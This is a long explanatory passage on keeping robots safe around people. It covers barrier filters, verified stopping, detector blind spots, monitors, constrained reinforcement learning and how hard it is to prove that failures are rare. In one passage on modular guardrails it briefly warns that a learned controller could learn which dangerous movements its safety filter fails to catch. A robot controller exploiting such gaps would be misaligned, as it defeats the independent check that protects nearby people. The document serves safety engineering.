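
The command affects the condition because it determines how *h* changes. If the person is standing still 2 metres away, the filter allows a proposed speed of 1 m/s but reduces 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s. An arm has several joints and needs a separate condition for each relevant pair of points on the robot and the person, but a computer can still solve the problem hundreds of times a second.

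The gain must be low enough that the robot can brake as hard as the condition requires. A robot that approaches a stationary person as fast as the condition allows must decelerate at *γ*²*h*, or 1.5 m/s² in the example. With a gain of 3 per second, it could approach at 4.5 m/s but would have to brake at 13.5 m/s², about four times as hard as the arm in the earlier stopping example.

### Predicting the stop

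The current distance is a poor choice of *h* for a physical arm because the arm cannot change speed instantly. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) instead define *h* as the smallest distance the robot and the person would reach if the robot began an emergency stop now, minus a margin of 0.25 metres. They assume that the robot keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the person's acceleration stays constant.

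Someone who is already slowing down therefore needs less room than the standard protective distance provides. If they step forward instead, the margin has to cover the extra distance. The filter recalculates 500 times a second, which limits the error, but the arm cannot respond that quickly.

Parma and colleagues compared this approach with the conventional speed rule in simulation, using the same recorded human movements for each. In 15,000 seconds, the arm completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place task under the conventional rule and 994 with a simple barrier filter. But with the simple filter, the arm reached only 63% of the points it was supposed to visit, and its evasive movements took it into the operator's workspace. A second version of the filter kept the arm close to its planned path and mostly adjusted its speed. With this version, the arm completed 789 rounds and reached 93% of the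 points.

The simple filter changes a command "as little as possible" by picking the nearest acceptable one at each instant. Its detours show a weakness of this method, since a series of small changes can take the arm somewhere nobody planned. Part of the large gain in productivity also comes from different assumptions. The conventional rule assumed that the person approached at 1.6 m/s, while the new filters used the person's measured movement.

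### Verified stopping

The method of comparing everywhere the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops is called reachability analysis. It doesn't need a barrier function, but the robot must always have a verified stop ready. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, describe a version that works as follows:

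1. The robot always has a verified plan, which consists of one short step along its path followed by a complete stop.
2. While it carries out that step, the computer draws up the next plan, with one further step and a new stop.
3. The computer calculates all the space that the robot would sweep through under the new plan and all the space that the person could reach by the end of it.
4. If the two do not overlap, the robot adopts the new plan. If they do, it carries out the stop from the old plan, which the computer has already verified.

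The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and every later step leaves it with a verified way back to rest. By induction, it always has a safe option, as long as the assumptions hold.

The computer represents the person's arms and body as cylinders with rounded ends and the hands as spheres, and expands each shape in every direction at 2 m/s. The robot arm took up to 174 milliseconds to stop, and sensing and communication added 12 milliseconds, so each shape grew by about 0.37 metres. When someone is fairly close, the computer alternately accepts and rejects new plans, so the robot arm moves slowly without stopping completely. It never leaves its planned path, which makes it easier to predict than an arm that swerves.

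None of this depends on why the controller chose a movement. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) puts a shield of this kind around a neural network that learned by trial and error. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) offers a similar shield for training and testing such controllers. The shield turns each action into a trajectory and checks it repeatedly as the robot moves. For handovers, which require contact with the person, it can slow the arm to 5 millimetres per second before contact instead of stopping it.

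### Tests with people and real arms

Pereira and colleagues tested verified stopping on 28 healthy volunteers aged 22 to 30. Each volunteer assembled a children's jigsaw at a table outside the robot's workspace. The pieces lay at the base of the robot's arm, so the volunteer had to reach in for them one at a time. The arm moved between three positions in random order, at up to 0.43 m/s. It used verified stopping for 15 volunteers. For the other 13, it stopped whenever they came within 0.37 metres of its workspace, even if the arm was at the other end. Each volunteer completed the puzzle 12 times with the robot running, over three days.

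With verified stopping, the robot lost a median of 36 seconds per puzzle to slowing and stopping, compared with 57 seconds with the fixed zone. One volunteer reported taking pieces from one side while the robot was on the other, which would have made no difference with a fixed zone. The volunteers were no faster with verified stopping. After the first round, there was no clear difference in how safe they felt, but after 12 rounds those with the fixed zone felt safer, so people may not feel safe beside a moving robot even when it has been proven safe.

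In *An experimental evaluation of robot stopping approaches for improving fluency*, 27 volunteers repeatedly walked into the workspace of another working arm. Once again, safety zones that changed size as the arm moved made the collaboration more fluent. Both experiments provide good evidence about efficiency but little about injury. Pereira's volunteers completed 336 short trials in total, far too few to show that accidents are rare. The researchers had also chosen movements that could not trap anyone.

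The shield in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* also allows contact if the robot's energy is low enough. Before each step, it checks whether the robot could trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of the arm. If the tool has a sharp edge, the shield permits 0.375 joules on contact with a free hand but only 0.02 joules with a trapped one. For a moving mass of 4.3 kilograms, roughly the arm's effective mass in one of the tests, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 and 0.10 m/s.

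In a live test, the arm with this shield covered 94% as much of its path as it would have without protection, compared with 56% when it had to stop before contact. The researchers also ran the arm into a force sensor, using four tool shapes and the settings for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded the limit. But they entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the collisions tested the energy calculation and not whether the robot could find a person.

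### When the assumptions fail

A proof of safety can sound more general than it is. In *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, Beckert, Pereira and Althoff claim a formal guarantee against collision "for every possible human behaviour". But calculating where a person could be requires a limit on how fast they can move, and without one the robot could never leave its starting position. *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018) is more cautious, stating that safety holds only under certain assumptions about human behaviour. It recommends adding such a system to other protections that work even if a collision happens.

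A safety filter depends on correct sensing. Pereira's volunteers wore reflective markers, which six cameras tracked. If a colleague without markers had walked in, the cameras would not have located them, and the filter could have approved a movement into their path. The design stops the robot if it detects a sensor fault or cannot confirm that it has found everyone, but this doesn't help when a sensor misses someone without warning, as one with a dirty lens may. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a filter kept a remotely operated humanoid's hand from hitting a small box in all four runs, but the system located the box from QR markers, which visitors to a home will not be wearing.

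The filter assumes a limit on how fast people move, and someone who trips can exceed it. Suppose a person trips 0.4 metres from Pereira's robot arm and throws out a hand at 3 m/s. The filter allows for 0.37 metres of human movement while the robot stops, so it may have approved the robot's current plan. The hand would cover the gap in 0.13 seconds, about 0.05 seconds before the robot stopped. Raising the assumed speed to 3 m/s would prevent this, but the robot would then need another 0.19 metres of clearance around everyone at all times.

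In a live test of their barrier filter, Parma and colleagues recorded moments when the predicted separation was already below the minimum and the arm was still moving towards the person. *h* had fallen faster than the motors could respond. The arm was braking, and it often reversed soon afterwards, but in those moments it was outside its safe set. They suggest using a larger margin. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the robot can always brake or retreat in time.

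**Constraints that do not conflict.** Suppose two people approach the robot on the track from opposite sides, both 2 metres away and walking at 1.6 m/s. The robot must retreat from each of them at 0.1 m/s. No command can do both, so the optimisation has no solution. In this situation, Parma's controller brakes as hard as the motors allow. Braking is sensible for an arm bolted to a ceiling, and the people on the track would still have time to notice that the robot has stopped. A robot that falls over when it stops would need a different fallback.

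The computer can also run out of time. Parma's solver failed to finish within its 2 milliseconds in 0.0004% of cycles, which is about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. The controller then repeats its previous command. At 1 m/s, one repeated command moves the arm 2 millimetres, so an isolated failure hardly matters. A long run of failures would be dangerous, especially when several people were close and the problem was hardest to solve.

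Physical contact makes it harder to find a suitable barrier function. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a robot's equations of motion change abruptly when its hand goes from moving freely to pressing, sticking or sliding. A single smooth barrier function often stops being valid at these changes. A robot that massages someone's back has to make contact and then control its force, which can rise sharply if the robot aims even slightly too deep. A requirement to keep a distance is much easier to express as a filter.

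### Remote operators and foundation models

People can be untrusted controllers too. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, studied robots that blend an operator's commands with those of an automatic assistant. Two commands that are safe individually can be dangerous when combined. If the operator steers left around a vase and the assistant steers right, averaging their commands can send the robot straight into it. The framework therefore applies the filter after blending. In simulations and a virtual-reality study, this reduced the time the robot spent violating its safety limits and increased its clearance from obstacles, without making it worse at its task.

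Filters might also protect people from robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are foundation models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A filter needs only the proposed movement from the model, so in principle it can treat the model like any other controller. Zhang and colleagues report that combining language-based planning with certified filters makes robots more robust in unfamiliar conditions, but that the robots still struggle when contact changes. They think safety for vision-language-action models lags partly because there is little data on failures and near misses during contact.

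*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares several filters from 2025 and 2026 that come close to this use. One of them, p-SSA, filtered a person's commands to a Unitree G1 humanoid, using obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset. Another, ConstrainedMimic, added limits to pre-trained networks that make a G1 follow a given movement, in simulation and on the physical robot. It required the shapes and positions of obstacles to be known in advance.

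These tests are encouraging because a filter that can correct a pre-trained network or a careless operator should also be able to correct some mistakes by a vision-language-action model. But the evidence is indirect. A human operator may notice a child in the way and stop before the filter has to act, so a test with an operator may contain few of the dangerous commands that a model would produce by mistake.

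A filter that keeps the robot away from every object would also prevent it from grasping the one it is supposed to pick up. VLPSA, a filter for robot arms, removes the target from its map of obstacles. In the electrical-switching experiment, a human operator selects the object that the robot may touch. If a vision-language-action model made this choice, the filter would depend on the controller it is meant to check, and it could stop protecting a hand that the model mistook for a glove.

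### Separate guardrails or one safe model

Some researchers hope to train safety into the controller, so that it rarely proposes anything dangerous. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that this cannot be enough. They accept that training improves a model's typical behaviour, but point out that catastrophic failures are rare in training data and that robots will encounter situations unlike those they trained on. With training alone, nothing stops a dangerous command from reaching the motors when the model fails.

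Their alternative has two gates that the controller cannot bypass. A decision gate checks the plan before the robot starts and can reject it or prompt the user for clarification. An action gate, such as a barrier filter or verified stopping, checks every movement. Engineers can test and update each gate separately, without retraining the controller.

The gates have to work together. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a household robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. If the gate instead tells the action gate to keep 1 metre from the child rather than the usual 0.3 metres, the robot can slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away. The action gate needs no concept of burns, because it receives the danger as a distance. (Whether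 the first gate can recognise such dangers reliably is a separate problem.)

Sinha and colleagues put more weight on the rest of the design. They consider safety an end-to-end problem that begins with data collection and includes training and hardware, with guardrails as a final, complementary layer. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because neither relies on one trained model for everything. But they also warn that a mismatch between modules can cause dangerous behaviour that neither module would produce alone. For example, a planner might approve a route based on where a child was half a second ago, while the action gate treats that position as current.

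Separating the controller from the safety filter can also make a robot less useful. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports that companies usually develop controllers and assess risks at different times, and that manufacturers often hide the details of their safety functions. A controller may then keep proposing movements that the filter will block. Kim and colleagues want controllers to learn from these rejections. This would probably reduce needless stops, but engineers would have to make sure the controller didn't also learn which dangerous movements the filter fails to catch.

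The case for using a separate filter to prevent injury by contact is strong, because its calculations are short enough to check and it can act within milliseconds. A well-trained controller is still useful, because it will need fewer corrections and can keep the robot out of situations where no safe command is left. Even with such a controller, there seems to be little reason to give up an independent check on the robot's movements.

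The case is weaker when the guard has to be a foundation model. Suppose a controller proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks and the guard misses one dangerous proposal in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the two models learned from similar data and the guard misses half of the controller's mistakes, that rises to once in 2,000. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for ways to measure how independent two models are. They also note that a large model may be too slow to judge a plan in time, in which case the action gate would have to restrict the robot while it waits for the judgment.

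Sinha and colleagues add that a guard for a robot that does many different tasks may need equally broad knowledge of what can go wrong. A filter that enforces a distance can be much simpler than the controller it checks, but a guard that has to recognise every misuse of a kitchen knife may not be much simpler than its controller.

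## What can learned safety mechanisms do, and how can their reliability be shown?

A filter that keeps a robot half a metre from people needs accurate information about where they are. Outside a laboratory, people don't wear reflective markers for motion tracking, so a robot usually has to find them with a trained network. Engineers also train monitors that warn when the robot is in unfamiliar conditions or about to fail, and they can train the controller itself to do less harm. These methods can make dangerous behaviour less frequent, but it is much harder to show that it has become rare enough.

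### Detecting people and predicting their movement

A person detector takes a camera image and draws a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the robot ignores any box that scores below it. Raising the threshold makes the robot stop less often for objects that the detector mistakes for people, such as coat stands, but it also makes the robot miss more people.

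*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.5, Cascade R-CNN missed 8% of the pedestrians, and three other detectors missed between 36% and 44%. One of those three, ALFNet, missed 34% at a threshold of 0.25 and 61% at 0.75. Many of the pedestrians were partly hidden or small in the image, so a detector on a robot two metres from someone should do better.

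A missed detection matters when it stops the robot from reacting. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) measured this by placing simulated, stationary robots in public videos of pedestrians. Each robot was supposed to signal a stop whenever someone was within 0.5 metres. An off-the-shelf detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other. Even with the most accurate of three methods for locating pedestrians, the system failed to signal a stop in 57% and 78% of the cases where someone was that close. Undetected people were the largest cause of these failures.

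Taiwo and Ekechi then added a margin for errors in position, so that a robot stopped if anyone might be too close. The share of dangerous moments in which a robot failed to stop fell from 41% to 15% in the first scene and from 71% to 47% in the second. But the robots also stood still unnecessarily for 12% and 14% of the time, up from about 1%. The cameras were high above the street, which is a difficult angle for this detector, so a camera at chest height would probably give better results. A factory that relies on ceiling cameras might face the same problem.

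Learning can also replace the assumption that everyone walks straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s. A network trained on recorded movements can predict where a person will probably be in the next second, which lets the robot work closer to someone who seems to be walking past. This mainly makes robots more efficient, and it does so by reducing the safety margin. In the earlier stopping example, the protective distance included 0.64 metres for the person's walking. A robot that predicted the person would walk past could drop most of that, but if the person then turned towards it, the distance would be up to 0.64 metres too short.

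### The people that detectors miss

Detectors miss people more often in some postures than in others. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes with the workers standing, then again with the same workers in postures taken from real site images. Their detector had found 87.5% of the people in a set of validation photographs. In the rendered scenes, it found 54.6% of the workers when they were standing and about 17 percentage points fewer when they were in the site postures.

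Crouching people take up less of the image, which explains only part of the drop. Among 130 clearly separated figures, the gap was 29 points, and it was still 18 to 25 points after the researchers matched the figures' heights. They fine-tuned the detector on only 200 images, so its overall miss rate is weak evidence about commercial systems. A general-purpose detector without this fine-tuning also did worse on the site postures, by about 15 points.

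The way companies prepare training data may be part of the cause. Agarwal and colleagues work for a construction robotics company whose software discards images when it cannot confidently estimate the position of a person's joints. By four measures, kneeling and bent workers passed this filter 26% to 66% as often as other people. The researchers had not yet checked the discarded images by hand. If the researchers are right, collecting more video will not fully solve the problem, because the filter will keep removing the images most useful for training the detector.

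Hidden legs also make people harder to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that Cascade R-CNN's miss rate was 9.6 points higher when the right knee was hidden and 5.2 points higher when a wrist was hidden. Beds, tables and laundry baskets often hide people's legs. The detectors also tended to miss people seen from the side, which is how a robot's camera usually captures someone crossing its path.

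*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that detection accuracy fell with darkness for every skin tone. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors. The largest gap was by age, as the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Overall gaps by gender and skin tone were about 1 point or less, although at night the detectors missed women noticeably more often than men. Newer detectors may have narrowed these gaps, but a home robot should not rely on a detector until someone has tested it on children.

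Clothing probably matters too, though few tests separate it from the rest of a person's appearance. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced their original standing figures with different ones, the share the detector found rose by about 17 percentage points, as big a difference as changing the figures' posture made.

### Monitors that warn of trouble

A monitor checks the robot's inputs or behaviour for problems. When it raises an alarm, the robot can slow down, stop or ask a person for help. One type compares the current camera image with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Another uses several networks trained separately for the same job and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. A third learns from recordings of successful and failed runs to estimate the chance that the current run will fail.

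These methods are harder to use with foundation models. Sinha and colleagues point out that running several copies of one takes too much computing power, and that robot makers can rarely inspect its training data. They also ask what would count as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions can misjudge danger. It may raise an alarm over new wallpaper that makes no difference to the task, yet miss a worker kneeling in a familiar warehouse. Sinha and colleagues therefore want uncertainty estimates to be relevant to the task, useful for deciding what to do next, and well calibrated. With good calibration, about one in ten of the runs given a 10% chance of failure will fail.

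Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in one task out of 1,000, and its monitor catches 90% of these failures but also raises an alarm in 2% of ordinary tasks. In 1,000 tasks, it will raise about 20 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so people may soon start to ignore it.

Monitors can still be useful where the robot has time to react. *Chemist Eye* (2025) describes a system of cameras and vision-language models that watches people in a robotic chemistry laboratory. Its better model was 97% accurate at telling standing people from those lying, sitting or crawling on the floor, any of which might mean an accident. The system also stopped the mobile robots every time the model detected that someone lacked protective equipment, but this result excludes the cases the model missed. An error rate of 3% is acceptable for an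 additional monitor in a laboratory, but far too high for the only protection against a moving arm.

### Training a controller to limit harm

In reinforcement learning, a controller practises a task many times, usually in simulation, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. If only the task earns reward, the controller has no reason to avoid damage along the way. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for each unsafe event and sets a budget for the total. If *R* is the total reward in one run of the task, *C* is the total cost and *d* is the budget, training looks for a controller that

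maximises E[*R*], subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*.

E[ ] is the expected value, or the average over all possible runs. In practice, the training program subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward. It raises the penalty while the average cost is over budget and lowers it once the cost is under budget.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a vision-language-action model in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Hazards included tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects near the target, a knife balanced on the edge of a table, and lit stoves. The robot received one penalty point for each unsafe event, or for each time step of a continuing one. The main baseline was FLaRe, which trains the same kind of model only to complete the task.

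| Simulated task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA reduced safety violations by 84% and raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points. On almost impossible tasks, it averaged 2.2 violations per run, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept bumping into things. This is useful because a robot that can't complete its task should still do little damage.

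SafeVLA set the limit for its robot's unsafe-behaviour score at 20% of FLaRe's score, so the limit depended on how badly an earlier robot behaved rather than on how much harm people would accept. The training helped mainly with hazards that the robot had practised. When the robot was trained in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its unsafe-behaviour score for finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0. The researchers reported that a physical two-armed robot avoided obstacles in the pick-up task as it had in simulation, but they gave no figures. None of the five types of hazard involved a person, so the evidence that this training protects people is indirect.

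### Why a limit on the average permits disasters

A limit on average cost per run does not distinguish frequent minor harm from rare severe harm. If the limit is 1, a robot that brushes against a table leg once in every run, at a cost of 1 each time, stays within it. So does a robot that causes no damage in 999 runs and damage with a cost of 1,000 in the next. *VLSA* (2025) makes the related criticism that reinforcement learning alone typically treats safety as a soft objective rather than a hard constraint.

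The cost function can also fail to distinguish a disaster from a minor accident. If it assigns one point to every event, a falling knife counts the same as a bump against a door. In the SafeVLA tests, the maximum cost of a run was about one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's, which is encouraging, but the constraint does not require that reduction in the worst runs.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, address part of this problem by training a second network to estimate the worst moment ahead instead of the total cost. They define a safety margin *ℓ*, which is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. Leaving aside a discount for later moments, the network estimates

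*V* = max min *ℓ*,

where the minimum is over all future moments and the maximum is over everything the robot could do. *V* is therefore the smallest margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from now on. A long stretch of safe behaviour cannot compensate for one terrible moment, as it can in an average.

During training, the controller learns only from the task reward when the estimated *V* is well above zero. Otherwise, it learns only to return to safety. A vision-language model supplies the margins by scoring images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it.

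ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five simulated environments, which covered navigation, fetching objects and reaching with an arm. The reductions ranged from 21% to 74% and averaged about 47%, although the paper's abstract gives 57%. ShieldVLA's success rate was also higher in all five, for example 45% compared with 34% for the arm. Tayal and Nambi counted a run as successful only if it had no safety violations, so their success rates are lower than those in the SafeVLA paper. ShieldVLA still failed or broke a safety rule in 32% to 68% of runs.

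The method doesn't rule out disasters, because *V* is a learned estimate and the scores behind it may be wrong. Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested it on a physical robot. Constrained training therefore cannot replace a separate safety filter, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that it reduces the need for the filter to intervene.

### Proving that failures are rare

Unlike a gate switch, a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so the obvious way to measure its reliability is to run the robot for a long time and count dangerous failures.

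Suppose a robot runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure. If failures happen at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of getting through *n* hours without one is *e*^(−*λn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test, we set this probability to 5%:

*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a robot runs for *n* hours without a failure, its true failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour, with 95% confidence. A failure-free test of 1,000 hours therefore shows only that the robot fails less than about once in 333 hours. Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and showing this would take 3 million hours of failure-free testing. One robot running day and night would need about 340 years to complete that test, and ten times as long for level e.

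The test can also reject a robot that meets the requirement. For example, a robot with a true rate of one failure in 2 million hours has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. If it fails once, the required test grows to about 4.7 million hours. To pass reliably, a robot needs to be much safer than the requirement.

The same calculation applies to runs of a task. Tayal and Nambi tested each controller on 200 runs per environment. Even if all 200 had been free of violations, the test would have shown only that violations occur in fewer than about 1.5% of runs.

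A large company could spread the hours over a fleet. A thousand robots running around the clock would reach 3 million hours in 125 days. But a software update can change the failure rate, and then the count should start again. The hours also have to resemble the robot's future use, since 3 million hours among warehouse workers would show little about safety around toddlers. Somebody also has to notice the failures, and if a detector misses a person who is walking away, nobody may find out.

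If someone steps into a robot's path once an hour and nothing else protects them, the detector must miss no more than about one approach in a million. The best street detector's 8% miss rate applies to single images, but a camera takes many images during one approach. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in six images in a row would be 0.08⁶, or about one in 4 million. But a worker who is kneeling in the first image will probably still be kneeling in the sixth, so a detector that misses them because of their posture may keep missing them. This is a good reason to distrust any reliability figure that treats video frames as independent tests.

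### Redundant sensors and simulation

A second sensor can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a robot detects people reliably. Suppose a camera system and a radar each miss a person on one approach in 1,000. Demonstrating this takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss for each sensor, or 6,000 in total. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million approaches, a rate that would take about 3 million approaches to demonstrate directly.

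But the 6,000 approaches don't show that the misses are independent. If the radar also misses one in 20 of the people the camera misses, both fail once in 20,000 approaches, 50 times as often as if the misses were independent. As with the two gate switches, the second sensor helps less when the same causes make both fail. A radar or a touch-sensitive skin works on a different physical principle from a camera, so it should share fewer failures with it, although a stack of boxes can hide someone from most sensors at once. If any one sensor can stop the robot, each additional sensor also adds false alarms.

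Simulation can provide millions of test hours without endangering anyone. SafeVLA drew on 150,000 simulated indoor scenes, far more than anyone could build. Simulation is good for finding failures, because a simulated failure often points to a weakness that engineers can then check on the physical robot. It is much less convincing as proof of a low failure rate. When Agarwal and colleagues swapped one set of rendered people for another, the detection rate changed by 17 points, so a simulated failure rate may depend heavily on how the people are rendered.

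Sinha and colleagues accept that a safety case for a general-purpose robot must rely heavily on offline tests, since real-world testing is slow, expensive and itself unsafe. They want researchers to use rigorous statistics to combine many imperfect simulated tests with a few real ones. This could reduce the number of physical tests needed when simulated and real results agree closely, but it cannot reveal a danger missing from both, such as a type of wheelchair that nobody put in the simulator or brought to the test hall.

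### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a guaranteed margin around a model's predictions without requiring knowledge of how the model works. Sinha and colleagues consider such methods promising for foundation models because they are light enough to add to an existing large model.

Take a network that predicts where a person will be in half a second. Engineers can calculate a margin for it as follows:

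1. They collect *n* recorded movements that the network did not train on.
2. For each movement, they measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable failure probability, *α*.
4. They take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) in the list, rounded up, as the margin.

With 999 recordings and an *α* of 1%, the margin is the 990th smallest error. If this error is 0.4 metres, the robot treats everything within 0.4 metres of the predicted position as occupied. The probability that the next person's actual position is within that distance is at least 99%.

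The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, although the margin will then be large. But it assumes that the new situation comes from the same mix of situations as the recordings. If engineers made the recordings in offices and the robot works in a nursery, the guarantee no longer applies.

The margin's coverage is also an average over everyone. If 5% of the recorded people were children, the margin could cover 99.9% of the adults' movements but only 82% of the children's and still reach 99% overall. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for each group, but they need enough recordings of every group and a reliable way to tell the groups apart.

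A failure probability of 1% is also far too high for a safety function. For an *α* of one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 recordings, because with fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list. The recordings should come from separate encounters, since successive frames of one video are too similar. Conformal prediction therefore still needs a huge amount of evidence for a safety function. It seems more useful for decisions where an occasional error is tolerable, such as when to slow down early or ask a person for help.

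### Certified hardware around an uncertified model

The most practical approach is to base the safety guarantee on certified parts rather than on the learned one. A certified bumper, speed limiter or laser scanner sets the limits, and the learned detector is allowed to make the robot more cautious but never less. If the detector misses someone, the robot is no more dangerous than it would be without a detector. When the detector works, the robot slows earlier and the certified parts need to intervene less often.

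*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a test of this arrangement with Pepper, a wheeled humanoid intended for a public library. Pepper detected most objects in its way, but its camera was not safety-rated, so the assessors could not count camera-based avoidance as certified protection. This left the bumper as a critical safeguard. A bumper works only after contact, so the robot's speed also matters. Pepper's target speed in autonomous mode was 0.3 m/s, but under remote control it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. A certified speed limit in both modes would have fixed this without improving the camera.

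The disadvantage is that the robot remains as slow as its certified parts require. Companies would prefer to let the learned system decide when the robot may go faster or keep working near people, but this makes the system a safety function that needs its own proof. A Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint describes a safety system from the chip maker Nvidia that interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops a humanoid when conditions are unsafe and lets it keep working when they are safe. An error by such a system does little harm if the stop is an addition to certified limits. But if the system's decisions replace those limits, failing to detect one person may be enough to cause an injury, and the maker has to show that such failures are as rare as those of any other safety function.

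## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

The last resort for bumpers, safety filters and learned monitors is usually to stop the robot. This suits an arm bolted to the floor, because once its brakes lock it has almost no energy left to hurt anyone. The proof behind verified stopping also treats a robot at rest as safe, so it fails if a robot at rest can hurt someone.

Engineers can repair the proof by choosing another safe state, such as sitting on the floor for a humanoid, and checking that the robot can always reach it. But reaching it requires time, power and working joints, and the right state depends on the robot and sometimes on what is happening around it.

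### Grippers, patient lifts and blocked corridors

The spring that keeps the bolt-sorting gripper closed in a power cut will also keep squeezing a worker's finger after someone presses the emergency stop. If each jaw presses with 200 newtons, the force stays above the 140-newton limit for lasting contact with a hand until somebody opens the jaws. A gripper that needs power to open cannot release the finger by itself once the stop has cut the power.

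A weaker spring would solve most of the problem. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, two jaws pressing with 140 newtons each can hold about 8.5 kilograms at rest, which is far more than a bolt weighs. A release lever that works without power would help with the remaining cases. Neither requires the gripper to distinguish a finger from a bolt.

A care robot that loses power while lifting someone out of bed could drop them. A 70-kilogram patient who falls half a metre lands with about 340 joules. Brakes that close when the power fails prevent the drop but leave the patient hanging. This is tolerable for a minute, but a longer wait may be dangerous if a sling presses on the chest. The robot therefore needs a reserve battery or a hand crank to lower the patient, and it should not begin a lift without enough charge to reverse it. Whether lowering is safe depends on what is underneath, but a sensor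 can detect whether the bed is still there.

A stopped robot can also do harm by being in the way. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks warns that a hospital delivery robot can block nurses who are rushing a critically ill patient to treatment. He also describes driverless cars that stopped at the scene of a fire, sometimes on top of the hoses, where firefighters could not move or communicate with them. His second law is that robots must not take away people's agency, particularly when the robots are failing. For a hospital cart, a handle and a brake release would satisfy much of this law, because the nurse already understands the emergency and only needs to push the cart aside.

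### The energy of a falling humanoid

A handle is less help with a two-legged robot that topples when its motors lose power. Mint gives the weight of 4NE1, a humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics, as 176 pounds, or 80 kilograms. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops 0.7 metres between standing and lying, the fall releases

*E* = *mgh* = 80 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 550 joules.

The 12-kilogram robot arm from the collision example may approach a free chest at 0.58 m/s, where its energy is ½ × 12 × 0.58², or about 2 joules. The falling humanoid has about 270 times as much. Near a trapped hand, the arm may move at only 0.15 m/s, where its energy is 0.14 joules, and the falling humanoid has about 4,000 times as much.

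Much of the 550 joules would go into the floor and the robot's own structure, but even 1% of it reaching a bystander would be more than twice the energy the arm carries. The robot may also come to rest on the person. Half its weight is about 390 newtons, nearly three times the limit for lasting contact with the chest.

Digit 5, which the American company Agility Robotics launched in September 2026, is heavier still. It weighs 128.8 kilograms and is 1.8 metres tall, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). The same drop would release about 880 joules, and a box of the maximum 22.7 kilograms, held a metre above the floor, would add about 220. Even NEO, the soft 30-kilogram home robot, would release about 200 joules if its centre of mass fell the same distance.

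A falling robot is also fast. If a 1.8-metre robot topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at √(3*gL*), or about 7.3 m/s. From a lean of five degrees, the fall takes roughly 1.3 seconds, so someone who needs a second to notice has about 0.3 seconds to get out of the way. The robot can land on anyone within 1.8 metres, or farther away if its arms are raised. A person standing at the 1.09-metre protective distance from the stopping example would be well within that range.

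### Brooks's advice on walking robots

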